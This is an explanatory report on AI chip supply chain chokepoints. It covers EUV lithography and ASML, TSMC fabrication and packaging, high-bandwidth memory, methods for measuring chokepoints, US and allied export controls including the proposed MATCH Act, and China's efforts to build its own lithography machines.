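# Chip supply chokepoints and the splitting of technology ecosystems: security risks for AI

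## How an AI chip is made, and what makes a supplier a chokepoint

Companies train and run modern AI models on AI accelerators, processors that Nvidia, Huawei and a few other firms design for this work. Making one takes many industrial steps in several countries, and only one to three firms in the world can do some of those steps well enough. A fire or an earthquake at such a firm could delay AI development everywhere. A government with authority over the firm can also cut off a rival. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, China restricts exports of minerals that chipmakers use, and each is trying to depend less on the other. If they succeed, the shared supply chain will split in two, which brings its own security risks.

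Chips matter so much because they provide AI compute, the total processing capacity available for training and running models. Developers also need data and good algorithms, but compute is the input that has to be manufactured. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economic study of the supply chain, cites a 2022 estimate that the compute used for training has doubled about every six months over the deep-learning era. At that pace, a developer who added no compute for a year would fall behind by a factor of four. Running models also takes chips, and NVIDIA's *Annual Review* (2026) puts inference, the running of trained models for users, ahead of training as the main workload. If supply were cut off, the accelerators already in data centers would keep working, but developers could not add more.

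### From design software to the data center

An accelerator starts as a design. Nvidia leads the design business, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) lists AMD and Broadcom as the other large designers, with Broadcom developing custom chips jointly with data-center operators such as Google. A modern chip holds billions of transistors, too many to place by hand, so engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to draw, simulate and check the circuits and prepare the physical layout. The main EDA suppliers are Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Production can then take more than a thousand process steps and, for some chips, require as many as 500 specialized chemicals. The same work stresses that losing one input can halt output far downstream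 even when everything else is available.

The designer sends the layout to a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' chips. The leading American designers use TSMC in Taiwan. Its factories, or fabs, build circuits on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, by repeatedly coating the surface, printing a pattern on it with light, etching the pattern in, and adding new material. The machines that print the finest patterns use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all of them. Each generation of manufacturing technology is called a process node and is named in nanometers, with smaller numbers for denser and more efficient chips.

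Memory makers meanwhile build high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed the processor data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply nearly all of it. Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory into one unit. In TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the processor die and the memory stacks lie side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between processor and memory, as the research group Epoch AI explains in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

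Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Wistron mount the finished units on boards and build the boards into server racks. This stage of the supply chain is the hardest to trace. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* locates this work in Asia, the United States and countries close to the data centers, such as Mexico. Some earlier steps are also moving to the United States. NVIDIA reports that it has begun production there, with chips from TSMC in Arizona, packaging by Amkor and SPIL, and assembly in Texas.

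| Step | Leading country | Main firm |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | United States | Synopsys, Cadence |
| Accelerator design | United States | Nvidia |
| EUV machines | Netherlands | ASML |
| Wafer fabrication | Taiwan | TSMC |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | SK Hynix |
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan | TSMC |
| Server assembly | Taiwanese firms, with plants in several countries | Foxconn |
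| Data-center operation | United States | Amazon, Microsoft, Google |

Every accelerator needs a processor die, memory and packaging capacity, so the scarcest of these limits how many can be finished. If a foundry delivers dies for 100,000 accelerators but memory makers supply enough for only 70,000, then 70,000 can be built and the remaining dies have to wait for more memory. The scarcest input changes over time. Epoch AI finds that packaging limited production in late 2024 and early 2025 and that memory became the limit during 2025. It expects leading-edge processor capacity to tighten next.

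If wafer fabrication alone stopped, suppliers could keep selling chips already in production for a short time. Epoch AI assumes a lag of 12 weeks between the use of a processor wafer and the sale of the finished chip, and of 8 weeks for packaging and memory, so the full effect on sales might take up to three months to appear.

### Measuring a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain with so few suppliers that losing them stops production for longer than stocks last. To find one, an analyst has to measure supplier concentration, substitution time (how long buyers need to replace a lost supplier at useful volume and quality) and the stocks that buyers hold.

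Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000 and a market split equally among four firms scores 2,500. American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu applied the index to the whole supply chain and got about 1,150 for the use of leading AI models, 1,410 for cloud services, 2,030 for design software and 10,000 for EUV machines. Concentration is therefore lowest near AI users, where most of the public argument about monopoly is focused, and rises toward the machines and materials.

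The index leaves out how long it takes to replace a supplier, which can reverse the ranking. In early 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its medical masks from China. When Beijing kept supplies at home, American shelves emptied, but within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. In *How to Fight an Economic War*, Fishman (2026) concludes that masks were never a chokepoint, because they were easy to replace. He contrasts them with rare earths, where a typical mining project takes nine years to reach production.

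The OECD, which has mapped the world's wafer capacity, found that a factory set up to make analog or power chips cannot switch to advanced processors or memory. It also found that different process technologies are not interchangeable, even at the same process node. World totals of chip capacity therefore overstate how much capacity could replace a lost plant.

The most useful idea for thinking about stocks is a model by David Simchi-Levi, an engineer at MIT, which MIT News describes in *Companies use MIT research to identify and respond to supply chain risks*. The model compares two durations for each site in a supply chain. Time to recover is how long the site needs to return to full function after a disruption, and time to survive is how long the chain can keep meeting demand without it. If time to recover is longer than time to survive, the chain will fail to meet demand. Substitution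 time replaces time to recover when the lost supplier will not return, or when its return depends on a government's decision.

A made-up example shows how the measures combine. Suppose the world builds 100,000 accelerators a month and each one needs two parts. Firm A makes 90% of the first part, and other firms can replace its output in one month. Firm B makes 30% of the second part, and replacing it takes 36 months. Buyers hold half a month's supply of each. Write *s* for the lost supplier's share, *T* for the substitution time in months and *K* for the stock in months of normal use. Lost production, in months of normal output, is then roughly

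*s* × *T* − *K*, or zero if the result is negative.

Losing firm A reduces output by 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4 months, or 40,000 accelerators. Losing firm B reduces it by 0.3 × 36 − 0.5 = 10.3 months, or 1.03 million accelerators, about 26 times as many. If buyers doubled their stock of the first part, they would lose nothing when firm A failed, but doubling their stock of the second part would reduce the loss from firm B's failure by only 50,000 accelerators. Yet the concentration index is higher for the first part, at 8,100 (if firm A's rivals are all tiny), than for the second, at 3,400 (if three firms hold 40%, 30% and 30% of the market).

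The formula is crude because it assumes that all the replacement capacity arrives on the last day. If new capacity came in steadily over the period, firm A's failure would cause no loss of output, but firm B's would still cause a loss of 4.9 months of output. The formula also assumes that the surviving suppliers have no spare capacity, which is nearly true in 2026. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in June that customers wanted more than the company could supply (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). The four largest American accelerator designers used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafer capacity in 2024 and 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, so in a processor shortage they could outbid the makers of phones and PCs. They could get little extra HBM or advanced packaging this way, because almost all of both already goes to AI.

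An input's price is a poor guide to how much damage losing it would do. Akimitsu points out that a price rise adds to a product's cost only in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If a mineral makes up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, a tenfold price rise adds less than 1%, but if nobody can get the mineral, the chip cannot be made. At Ford, Simchi-Levi's team found that the suppliers the company spent most on carried only moderate risk, while the largest exposures came from small firms selling parts for about ten cents. *Managing Risks and Disruptions in Automotive Supply Chain* sets out the method Simchi-Levi used there, which estimates the effect of losing a supplier before considering how likely the loss is. That order suits chips because nobody has a reliable figure for the chance of a war or an embargo.

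### Weaponized interdependence

A government can deliberately stop production at the same points where it could fail by accident. *Weaponised interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, is the standard account of how this works. They argue that key networks have become concentrated in a few hubs because newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections, large operators have lower costs, and central firms learn faster. Companies build these hubs for efficiency, but each hub lies in some country's territory or under its law, which gives that country's government power over everyone who needs the hub. Farrell and Newman were responding to a liberal view of globalization, which Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had done most to develop. On that view, lopsided networks even out with time, and coercion hurts both sides because countries that trade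 come to depend on each other.

The power takes two forms. The *chokepoint effect* is the government's ability to shut an adversary out of the hub or punish it for using the hub. The *panopticon effect* is the government's ability to watch what passes through the hub, and is named after Jeremy Bentham's plan for a building where a few people can observe everyone else. Both effects require the state to have legal or physical control of the hub and domestic institutions that can use that control.

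In both of Farrell and Newman's case studies, those institutions determined what governments could do. SWIFT, a messaging system based near Brussels, carries payment instructions for some 11,000 financial institutions. The United States and its European allies could use it both to watch payments and to cut banks off, as long as they agreed. American agencies could also collect vast amounts of information from internet traffic passing through American hubs, but the government had no comparable way to make internet companies shut others out.

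Judging by the 2019 evidence, Farrell and Newman's theory fits chips only partly. They tested it on finance and the internet, where people join a network because others are already on it, and mentioned supply chains mostly in passing. A foundry's position comes more from scale and accumulated skill. The hubs of chipmaking are also spread across Dutch, Taiwanese, South Korean and American jurisdictions, and under the theory, governments in such cases need one another's help to deny access.

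Governments deny access mainly through export controls, which legally require a government license before a good or technology goes to certain places, users or uses. Licensing also produces the panopticon effect. Some companies applying to export Chinese rare earths have been asked for their customers' identities, photographs of production lines and details of processing methods, according to the Asia Society.

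Farrell and Newman also identify limits to the theory. The oil market has too many sellers to have a single point of control. Using leverage also weakens it, because targets try to become less dependent. When the United States moved in 2018 to cut off the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE from its suppliers, China seems to have rethought its reliance on foreign chips altogether. Farrell's later essay, *The Weaponized World Economy*, describes a United States that has to defend itself against other powers' chokepoints.

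### Three dangers

An accidental interruption affects everyone who uses the hub. Farrell and Newman recount how a ship's anchor cut two undersea cables near Egypt in 2008, and large parts of the Middle East and South Asia lost their internet connections. An earthquake or fire at a chip plant would likewise affect everyone who relies on the plant, and the formula above gives a first estimate of the damage.

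When a government deliberately denies supply, it also matters whether it can hurt the target much more than itself. Fishman makes this a condition for a true chokepoint. In his account, China easily meets this condition, since its rare-earth exports earned it only about $3.4 billion in 2024. He also requires a near monopoly, around 90% of the market in his main examples, which seems to rule out firm B with its 30%. The two views are compatible. If firm B refuses to supply a country, that country can bid for the other 70%, so the shortage spreads over all buyers and makes a poor weapon against one of them. But if firm B burns down, the world still loses 30% of its output for three years.

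The remaining danger comes from fragmentation, the division of a shared technology ecosystem into separate ones aligned with rival blocs. A technology ecosystem is a set of chips, software, tools, suppliers and customers that work together and are hard to leave. Once a country leaves the shared ecosystem, outsiders have less to threaten it with and see less of what it builds.

The loss of visibility matters to people who want international limits on AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that tracking the supply of AI chips is comparatively easy because fewer than 20 fabs are needed to make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies on the same concentration of production, but acknowledges that China's emerging domestic supply chain already produces some notable AI chips.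 A complete domestic chain would protect China from an earthquake in Taiwan or an American embargo. Foreign governments would then need China's consent to learn how many accelerators it was making.

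## Lithography machines and the controls on chipmaking tools

Lithography, the printing of circuit patterns with light, is the most concentrated step in making an AI chip because only ASML makes EUV machines. China has never received one, but it still makes fairly advanced chips with older ASML equipment that the company's engineers help maintain. The US Congress is close to passing a law aimed at both the equipment and the engineers.

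For each layer of a chip, a machine shines light onto a patterned plate called a mask, and lenses or mirrors shrink the image onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The finest pattern that one exposure can print follows from a short formula:

half-pitch = *k* × *λ* / NA

The smallest half-pitch a lithography machine can print is *kλ*/NA, where half-pitch is half the distance between the centers of neighboring lines. The wavelength of the light is *λ*, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics bring to the wafer. The factor *k* depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nm light and keep a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. With *k* at 0.3, they reach a half-pitch of 43 nm, while an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine, with 13.5 nm light and an NA of 0.33, reaches 12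 nm.

Node names stopped matching real dimensions long ago. The tightest wiring on TSMC's first 7 nm chips had a half-pitch of about 20 nm. In a single exposure, an EUV machine can print wiring that fine, but a DUV machine can get no finer than 36 nm, even at the lowest possible *k*.

### How an EUV machine works

ASML's machines make EUV light from tin. A generator fires about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second through a vacuum chamber, each about a third as wide as a human hair. A carbon dioxide laser hits every droplet twice. The first, weaker pulse flattens the droplet into a disc, and the second turns the disc into a plasma many times hotter than the surface of the sun. The plasma gives off light at 13.5 nm, and a curved mirror gathers it and sends it into the rest of the machine.

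Air and glass both absorb extreme ultraviolet light, so the machine works in a near-vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, spaced so that the faint reflections from all the layers add up. Even so, a good mirror reflects only about 70% of the light. The light typically reflects eleven times between the plasma and the wafer, which leaves about 2% of it (0.7¹¹). A source rated at 500 watts therefore delivers roughly 10 watts to the wafer, and a weak source makes the machine very slow.

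The mask is a mirror. It moves in step with the wafer while a narrow strip of light sweeps across both, and the final mirrors shrink the pattern to a quarter of its size. The machine then shifts to the next spot on the wafer and repeats the exposure. It must align each layer with the one below to within about a nanometer. ASML's current standard model prints about 220 wafers an hour.

An EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts, and ASML buys from about 5,000 suppliers across all its products. A few of these suppliers are as hard to replace as ASML. In Germany, Zeiss polishes the mirrors and Trumpf builds the laser. Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013, develops the light source. A competitor would have to reproduce the work of all these companies in addition to ASML's own.

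ASML is the only company that sells EUV lithography machines, partly because of how the technology was developed. American national laboratories and a group of companies led by Intel did much of the early research in the 1990s. ASML got access to that research, while its Japanese rivals Nikon and Canon did not and later gave up on EUV. ASML had a prototype in 2001, and Intel, Samsung and TSMC invested in the company in 2012 to speed up the work, but the first commercial chips made with EUV did not come out until 2019. A standard machine now costs around $200 million, and only about five companies buy them in quantity, so a second supplier would have few customers to pay for two decades of development.

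If ASML's factory burned down, fabs could keep printing chips with the machines they have, and the loss would first limit their growth. How long those machines kept working would depend on servicing. The newsletter ChinaTalk explains in *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* that toolmakers keep full-time staff inside fabs to calibrate equipment, do preventive maintenance and replace worn parts. A DUV machine, for example, regularly needs a new excimer laser, the gas laser that produces its light.

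This gives the seller's government a hold over machines that have already left the country. In the formula for lost production, a buyer's installed machines are a stock that could last for decades, but could run down in a few years without parts and expert help.

### Printing finer patterns with older machines

A fab without EUV can split a dense pattern across several exposures. In the simplest method, it puts every second line on one mask and the remaining lines on another. It prints and etches the first set, coats the wafer again, and prints the second set in the gaps. This doubles the density of lines if the second exposure is precisely aligned with the first.

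Another method avoids the second alignment. The fab prints one line, deposits a thin film on both sides, and removes the original line, which leaves two narrow lines. Repeating the process gives four. The fab then needs more masks to cut the lines where the circuit requires a gap.

TSMC made its first 7 nm chips with DUV machines in 2018. SMIC, China's largest foundry, followed in 2023 with a chip for Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. SMIC used DUV machines it had stockpiled from ASML before export restrictions took effect, according to *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS.

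The method is expensive. An ASML comparison from the 2010s counted 34 lithography steps for the critical layers of a 7 nm chip with DUV alone, and 9 with EUV. Every extra exposure takes machine time, so a fab needs more scanners for the same output, and each one brings another chance of error. If each step succeeded on 99% of chips, 91% would survive 9 steps and 71% would survive 34. (Real defects are less regular, but they accumulate in the same way.)

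The *Financial Times* reported in February 2024 that SMIC charged 40–50% more than TSMC for 7 nm and 5 nm production, and that its yield, the share of chips that work, was less than a third of TSMC's. If those prices were per wafer, each working SMIC chip cost more than four times as much as one from TSMC. SMIC's yields have probably improved since then, and a government that values independence can pay the difference.

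CSIS described rumors of a Chinese 5 nm process as disproven, but in December 2025 TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study them, identified a new SMIC process in a Huawei phone. It was denser than SMIC's 7 nm process but much less dense than what TSMC and Samsung call 5 nm. The lack of EUV machines has made each advance more expensive for China without setting a firm limit, so the United States has turned its attention to DUV machines and their maintenance.

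### How the controls on tools grew

SMIC ordered an EUV machine in 2018. The Dutch government had issued an export license, but after American lobbying it let the license lapse in 2019.

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department went much further by requiring licenses for American tools going to Chinese plants that make processors at 16 or 14 nm and below, or memory chips beyond certain thresholds. The rules also barred American citizens and residents from helping such plants without a license. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, the main American toolmakers, pulled their engineers out within days.

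Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell competing equipment, so Washington pressed both governments to adopt similar controls. Japan began to license exports of 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands did the same for ASML's more capable DUV machines that September. Chinese fabs used the delay to buy as much equipment as they could. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from about 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023 and 41% in 2024. Much of this equipment was for older kinds of chips, but the surge shows that announcing controls well before they start gives buyers time to stockpile.

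The three countries' rules still differ on servicing. ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron can maintain machines in Chinese fabs that are known to make advanced chips, but American companies cannot. According to ChinaTalk, the United States has not substantively updated its own controls on chips and tools since December 2024.

The rules also affect South Korean companies. Samsung makes storage memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes working memory in Wuxi and storage memory in Dalian. These plants supply a large share of both companies' output and depend on American tools. The United States first gave them a one-year exemption, then made it open-ended in October 2023. In August 2025 it announced that the exemption would end on December 31. It then approved licenses for 2026 only, so the companies now need permission each year to bring in equipment. Washington said it would allow them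 to operate the existing plants but not to expand or upgrade them. None of the three plants makes HBM, but a disruption at any of them would tighten a memory market that already limits accelerator production. The annual review therefore gives the United States leverage over South Korea, an ally, as well as over China.

### The MATCH Act

In April, members of both parties in Congress introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, to close the gap between American and allied rules. Within 60 days of its passage, American agencies would list the equipment and the Chinese plants the act covers. They would ask allied governments to stop sales of that equipment to all of China. They would also ask them to require licenses for any exports to the listed plants and for servicing there, and to refuse those licenses as a matter of policy. By day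 150, the agencies would have to certify that every allied supplier country had complied, or name those that had not.

The United States would apply its own controls to exports from a country on that second list. It would do so through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. The bill would expand the rule to cover foreign products with any controlled American content. It would also let officials restrict the American components that foreign machines need, which exposes ASML because of Cymer. A company that defied the rules could face fines and lose access to American technology, and ChinaTalk notes that the United States could also seize its assets.

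A substitute text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee considered later in April is softer in several places:

| | As introduced | Committee substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest possible extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Exports to listed plants | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at listed plants | License, with policy of denial | License, with no explicit instruction to refuse |
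| Expiry | After 5 years | After 5 years |

The *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) defines servicing to include remote diagnosis, software updates, training and advice. It exempts existing plants in China that remain foreign-owned. This would spare the Samsung and SK Hynix factories from the new restrictions, though they would still need their annual licenses. The restrictions also cover every Chinese company that makes chipmaking equipment, so that foreign parts could not go into Chinese replacements for ASML's machines.

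The committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 on April 22, according to the conservative think tank American Compass, which also reports that a stronger version went into the Senate's annual defense bill. On December 8, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considered the proposal too broad and thought it might slip to the next year. A day later, The Business Times reported in *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) that the act was in the House's final version of the defense bill, and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. The act was not yet law as of December 9. If it takes effect before the end of the month, a 150-day deadline would give allies until May 2027, and a 240-day deadline would give them until August.

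### Objections from the allies, and the replies

The Dutch government objects mainly to the Match Act's reach beyond US borders. Its foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The lower house of the Dutch parliament asked Congress not to pass the bill in its current form (Nieuws.nl, *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen*, 2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, flew to Washington in December for what ABC News (2026) called a last-ditch bid to stop it. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also holds that allies should agree on export restrictions by consultation.

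ChinaTalk cites a 1982 precedent that favors the objectors but considers it a weak comparison. The Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to continue, and the administration withdrew the order within months. However, European leaders saw the pipeline as vital to their energy security, while sales of chip tools to China matter mostly to a few companies. The United States has also been negotiating over these tools for years, and the Netherlands and Japan have quietly accepted its use of the foreign direct product rule against smuggling through other countries.

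ASML still has a lot of revenue at stake. Stanciuc puts China's share of its revenue last year at nearly a third, while IO+ puts it at about a fifth. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. ASML's shares fell by more than 3% on December 9. The company said the effect would depend heavily on coordination between governments and on how officials implemented the law, according to trend's *ASML besorgt über US-Exportkontrollen* (2026).

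Supporters answer that a ban covering all of China would deal with two problems in the present rules. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) argues that American toolmakers face tougher rules than Dutch and Japanese ones, and that China gets around restrictions on named companies by buying through front companies.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that a ban would only make Chinese companies develop their own machines faster. This is plausible, since a Chinese fab has little reason to use an inferior local machine while it can buy from ASML. But CSIS points out that China made lithography a national priority before the American controls began. The bill would add pressure to an effort that is already large, and it is unclear how much that pressure would speed up the effort compared with how much losing ASML's help would hurt Chinese chipmakers.

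In July, Beijing also denounced the MATCH Act and two related proposals as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Beijing could retaliate with its own controls on rare earths.

### Would a servicing ban work?

China has imported hundreds of immersion DUV machines from the Netherlands, according to the Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), which supports the bill. FDD Action expects ending service could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. Some experts cited by ChinaTalk think the foreign tools in advanced fabs would stop working within a year without servicing.

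There are good reasons to doubt the shorter estimate. Most of the engineers who service these machines in China are Chinese, and ASML and Tokyo Electron hire them locally. If the companies left, fabs could hire the same people. American engineers left in October 2022, and the fabs that lost them went on to make more advanced chips. That experience is only a partial guide, because the Dutch and Japanese companies stayed.

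Spare parts would be harder to find. China has some substitutes, including lasers from the Beijing company RSLaser, and unauthorized suppliers sell copies of other parts. Chinese machines for etching and depositing material are already near the level that advanced chips need, but ChinaTalk judges that Chinese lithography machines are not. If ASML's machines stopped working, Chinese production of advanced chips might halt for some years.

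A ban would probably reduce output gradually, as parts wore out and machines printed fewer wafers and aligned them less accurately. Multiple exposure depends on accurate alignment, so chips with the finest features would be affected first. Enforcement would matter as much as the wording. For instance, it is unclear whether Cymer and its Japanese competitor Gigaphoton could keep supplying lasers for machines that ASML may not service.

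### China's own machines

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year, using parts salvaged from older foreign machines. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor and generated EUV light, but it had not produced a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

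Research on the light source gives a rough idea of how far China is behind ASML. In 2025, a group at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics led by Lin Nan, another former ASML scientist, reported converting 3.42% of a laser's energy into usable EUV light. ASML's sources convert about 5.5% or more. The Chinese group used a solid-state laser, which is smaller and wastes less electricity than a carbon dioxide laser, so the lower conversion rate doesn't necessarily rule it out.

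But the Shanghai figure comes from a laboratory experiment, and a fab needs a source that runs day and night at high power. ASML's machines had sources of about 10 watts in the early 2010s and printed only a few wafers an hour. The company first demonstrated 250 watts, enough for volume production, in 2017. Its sources had reached about 600 watts by February 2026. That month, it announced that it had achieved 1,000 watts in tests and expected this to raise output to about 330 wafers an hour by 2030.

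Making EUV light is an early milestone. To produce chips in volume, China would also need mirrors close to the quality of Zeiss's, masks with almost no defects, stages that align layers to about a nanometer, and parts that survive months of exposure to tin debris. ASML took 18 years to get from its prototype to commercial chips. China may be faster, because its engineers know that the design works and some helped build it. Still, a working chip in 2028 or 2030 would not mean that Chinese fabs could make millions at a tolerable cost, and volume production before the early 2030s looks unlikely.

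Claims of Chinese breakthroughs also deserve caution because local governments and companies have strong incentives to exaggerate. CSIS gives the example of Xizhi, an electron-beam machine from Hangzhou. It can draw lines 8 nm wide, but it writes the pattern point by point, which is far too slow for mass production. Such machines are useful for research and for making masks, yet Chinese media presented Xizhi as a way to do without ASML's machines.

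Chinese-made DUV machines could matter sooner than EUV. SMEE, China's leading lithography company, makes some DUV tools but mostly sells older types. Even for the older i-line machines, which use 365 nm light, it holds only 4% of the world market. A DUV machine that China's industry ministry promoted in 2024 had an alignment error of up to 8 nm, which is acceptable for older chips but would spoil a second exposure when lines are 20 nm wide. ASML's better immersion machines stay within about 1.5 nm.

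In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that SMIC was testing a more advanced immersion machine from a company linked to SiCarrier, a toolmaker with ties to Huawei. The machine was designed for 28 nm chips, and SMIC hoped to reach 7 nm with multiple exposures. It would have to match the alignment and reliability of ASML's machines in daily use, which may take several years. If it did, Chinese fabs could replace their ASML machines as they wore out, and a servicing ban would lose most of its effect long before China had a commercial EUV machine.

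## Processor manufacturing, packaging and memory in Taiwan and South Korea

TSMC makes the processors for nearly all the leading American accelerators, although Samsung and Intel own the same kinds of lithography machines. TSMC also does most of the packaging that joins these processors to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and two South Korean companies supply about five-sixths of that memory. A memory shortage that began in late 2025 will probably last into 2028. China also faces US restrictions on HBM sales, which have been in place since December 2024.

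### Why TSMC makes most leading-edge chips

A foundry has to spend heavily on a new process years before it knows what customers will order. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC raised its budget for plants and equipment to $60–64 billion for the year. Its chairman, C.C. Wei, said that developing a new process, building the capacity and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years. More than twenty companies made leading-edge chips in the early 2000s. Most dropped out as costs rose, including GlobalFoundries, which abandoned its 7 nm process in 2018. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still compete at the leading edge.

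TSMC can spread these costs over far more orders than its rivals can. It kept about two-thirds of its $46.7 billion third-quarter revenue after production costs, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on the company's October earnings call.

Large orders also improve yield. Engineers trace the causes of defects by running wafers and examining the failures, so a foundry that runs more wafers learns faster. If defects fall at random across a wafer, then roughly

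yield = e^(−*A* × *D*)

where *A* is the chip's area in square centimeters and *D* is the number of fatal defects per square centimeter. With *D* at 0.2, a phone processor of 1 cm² has a yield of 82%, and a large AI processor of 8 cm² has a yield of 20%. If engineers cut *D* to 0.1, the phone processor's yield rises to 90% and the AI processor's to 45%. The same improvement adds a tenth to the supply of phone processors and more than doubles the supply of AI processors. (Designers soften the effect by adding spare cores and switching off faulty ones.) TSMC usually starts a new process with phone chips, which tolerate early defects because they are small, and makes accelerators once yields are better. A competitor with few phone orders has to learn from larger and more expensive failures.

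Switching foundries is slow, so customers rarely do it. A chip's layout depends on the exact dimensions and electrical behavior of one foundry's transistors. To move, engineers have to redo the layout, make test chips and wait for the new foundry to prepare capacity. Wei estimates that this takes about five years. So the company with the best process gets the most orders, which pay for the next process and help the company learn it faster.

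Wei has an interest in making the switch sound hard, and some customers do split their orders between suppliers. Samsung has a $16.5 billion agreement with Tesla and orders for one of Nvidia's AI chips, as Zeng (2026) reports in *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion*. But Samsung's foundry business is less than a tenth the size of TSMC's.

Figures for TSMC's market share vary widely because they cover different markets. The best-known comes from TrendForce, a market research firm in Taipei, which put TSMC at a record 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, with Samsung at 5.9% and SMIC at 5.4%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The foundry market includes older kinds of chips and leaves out most companies that manufacture their own designs. Zeng adds those companies (except memory makers), along with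 packaging firms and mask makers, and expects TSMC to have 44% of this broader market in 2026.

TSMC's share of leading-edge production matters more for AI, and Epoch AI estimates it at about 90%. Its share of AI chips outside China is probably even higher, since Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon all use its 3–5 nm processes for their main accelerators. Huawei is cut off from TSMC and relies on SMIC.

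### How CoWoS joins processor and memory

TSMC does most of its advanced packaging in Taiwan, close to its main fabs. The basic version of CoWoS, one of its packaging methods, starts with an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that carries wiring but no transistors. TSMC prints the wiring on a wafer with older lithography equipment, etches vertical holes into the silicon and fills them with copper. Machines then place finished processor dies and memory stacks side by side on the interposer, and thousands of tiny solder bumps connect them to the wiring.

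Next, TSMC fills the gaps with resin and grinds the back of the interposer until the copper shows. It then cuts the wafer into units and mounts each one on a substrate, a larger base that fits onto a circuit board. Many newer accelerators use an interposer with small silicon bridges set in an organic layer, because a very large silicon interposer is hard to make and tends to crack.

HBM needs the interposer's fine wiring because each HBM3 stack has 1,024 data connections, compared with 64 for an ordinary memory module. An accelerator with eight stacks has to fit 8,192 of these connections within a few millimeters of the processor.

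Accelerators use up packaging capacity quickly because they are so large. A lithography machine can expose at most 858 mm² at a time, which is called the reticle limit. TSMC now produces packages five times that size and is developing versions nine and 14 times the limit, according to 张. A standard 300 mm wafer fits at most 16 of the five-reticle packages or nine of the nine-reticle ones, and fewer in practice because rectangles leave gaps along the wafer's round edge. When designers move to larger packages, TSMC has to process more wafers to deliver the same number of accelerators.

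Designers are also slow to try new packaging suppliers, since one fault can ruin a good processor and all the memory beside it.

TSMC has expanded its packaging capacity fast. Epoch AI cites estimates of 13,000–16,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, and Zeng gives a target of 125,000. Demand has grown faster. In July 2026, Wei said packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. TSMC outsources some of the work, mainly wafer testing and mounting units on substrates, to ASE, another Taiwanese company. Wei also welcomed Intel's EMIB-T, a rival packaging technology. TSMC earns most of its money from processor wafers, and it can sell more of them if someone else packages the chips.

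### Which step limits AI production

To find which input was scarcest in 2025, Epoch AI estimated the world supply of leading-edge processor wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM, and compared each total with the amount used by the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon).

Companies publish few of these quantities, so Epoch AI inferred them. For processors, it divided TSMC's revenue from 3–5 nm wafers by estimated wafer prices and scaled the result up to include other manufacturers. For packaging, it interpolated linearly between analysts' year-end capacity estimates. For memory, it used Micron's estimates that the HBM market was worth $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. It then shifted the periods to allow for the lag between using each input and shipping the chip.

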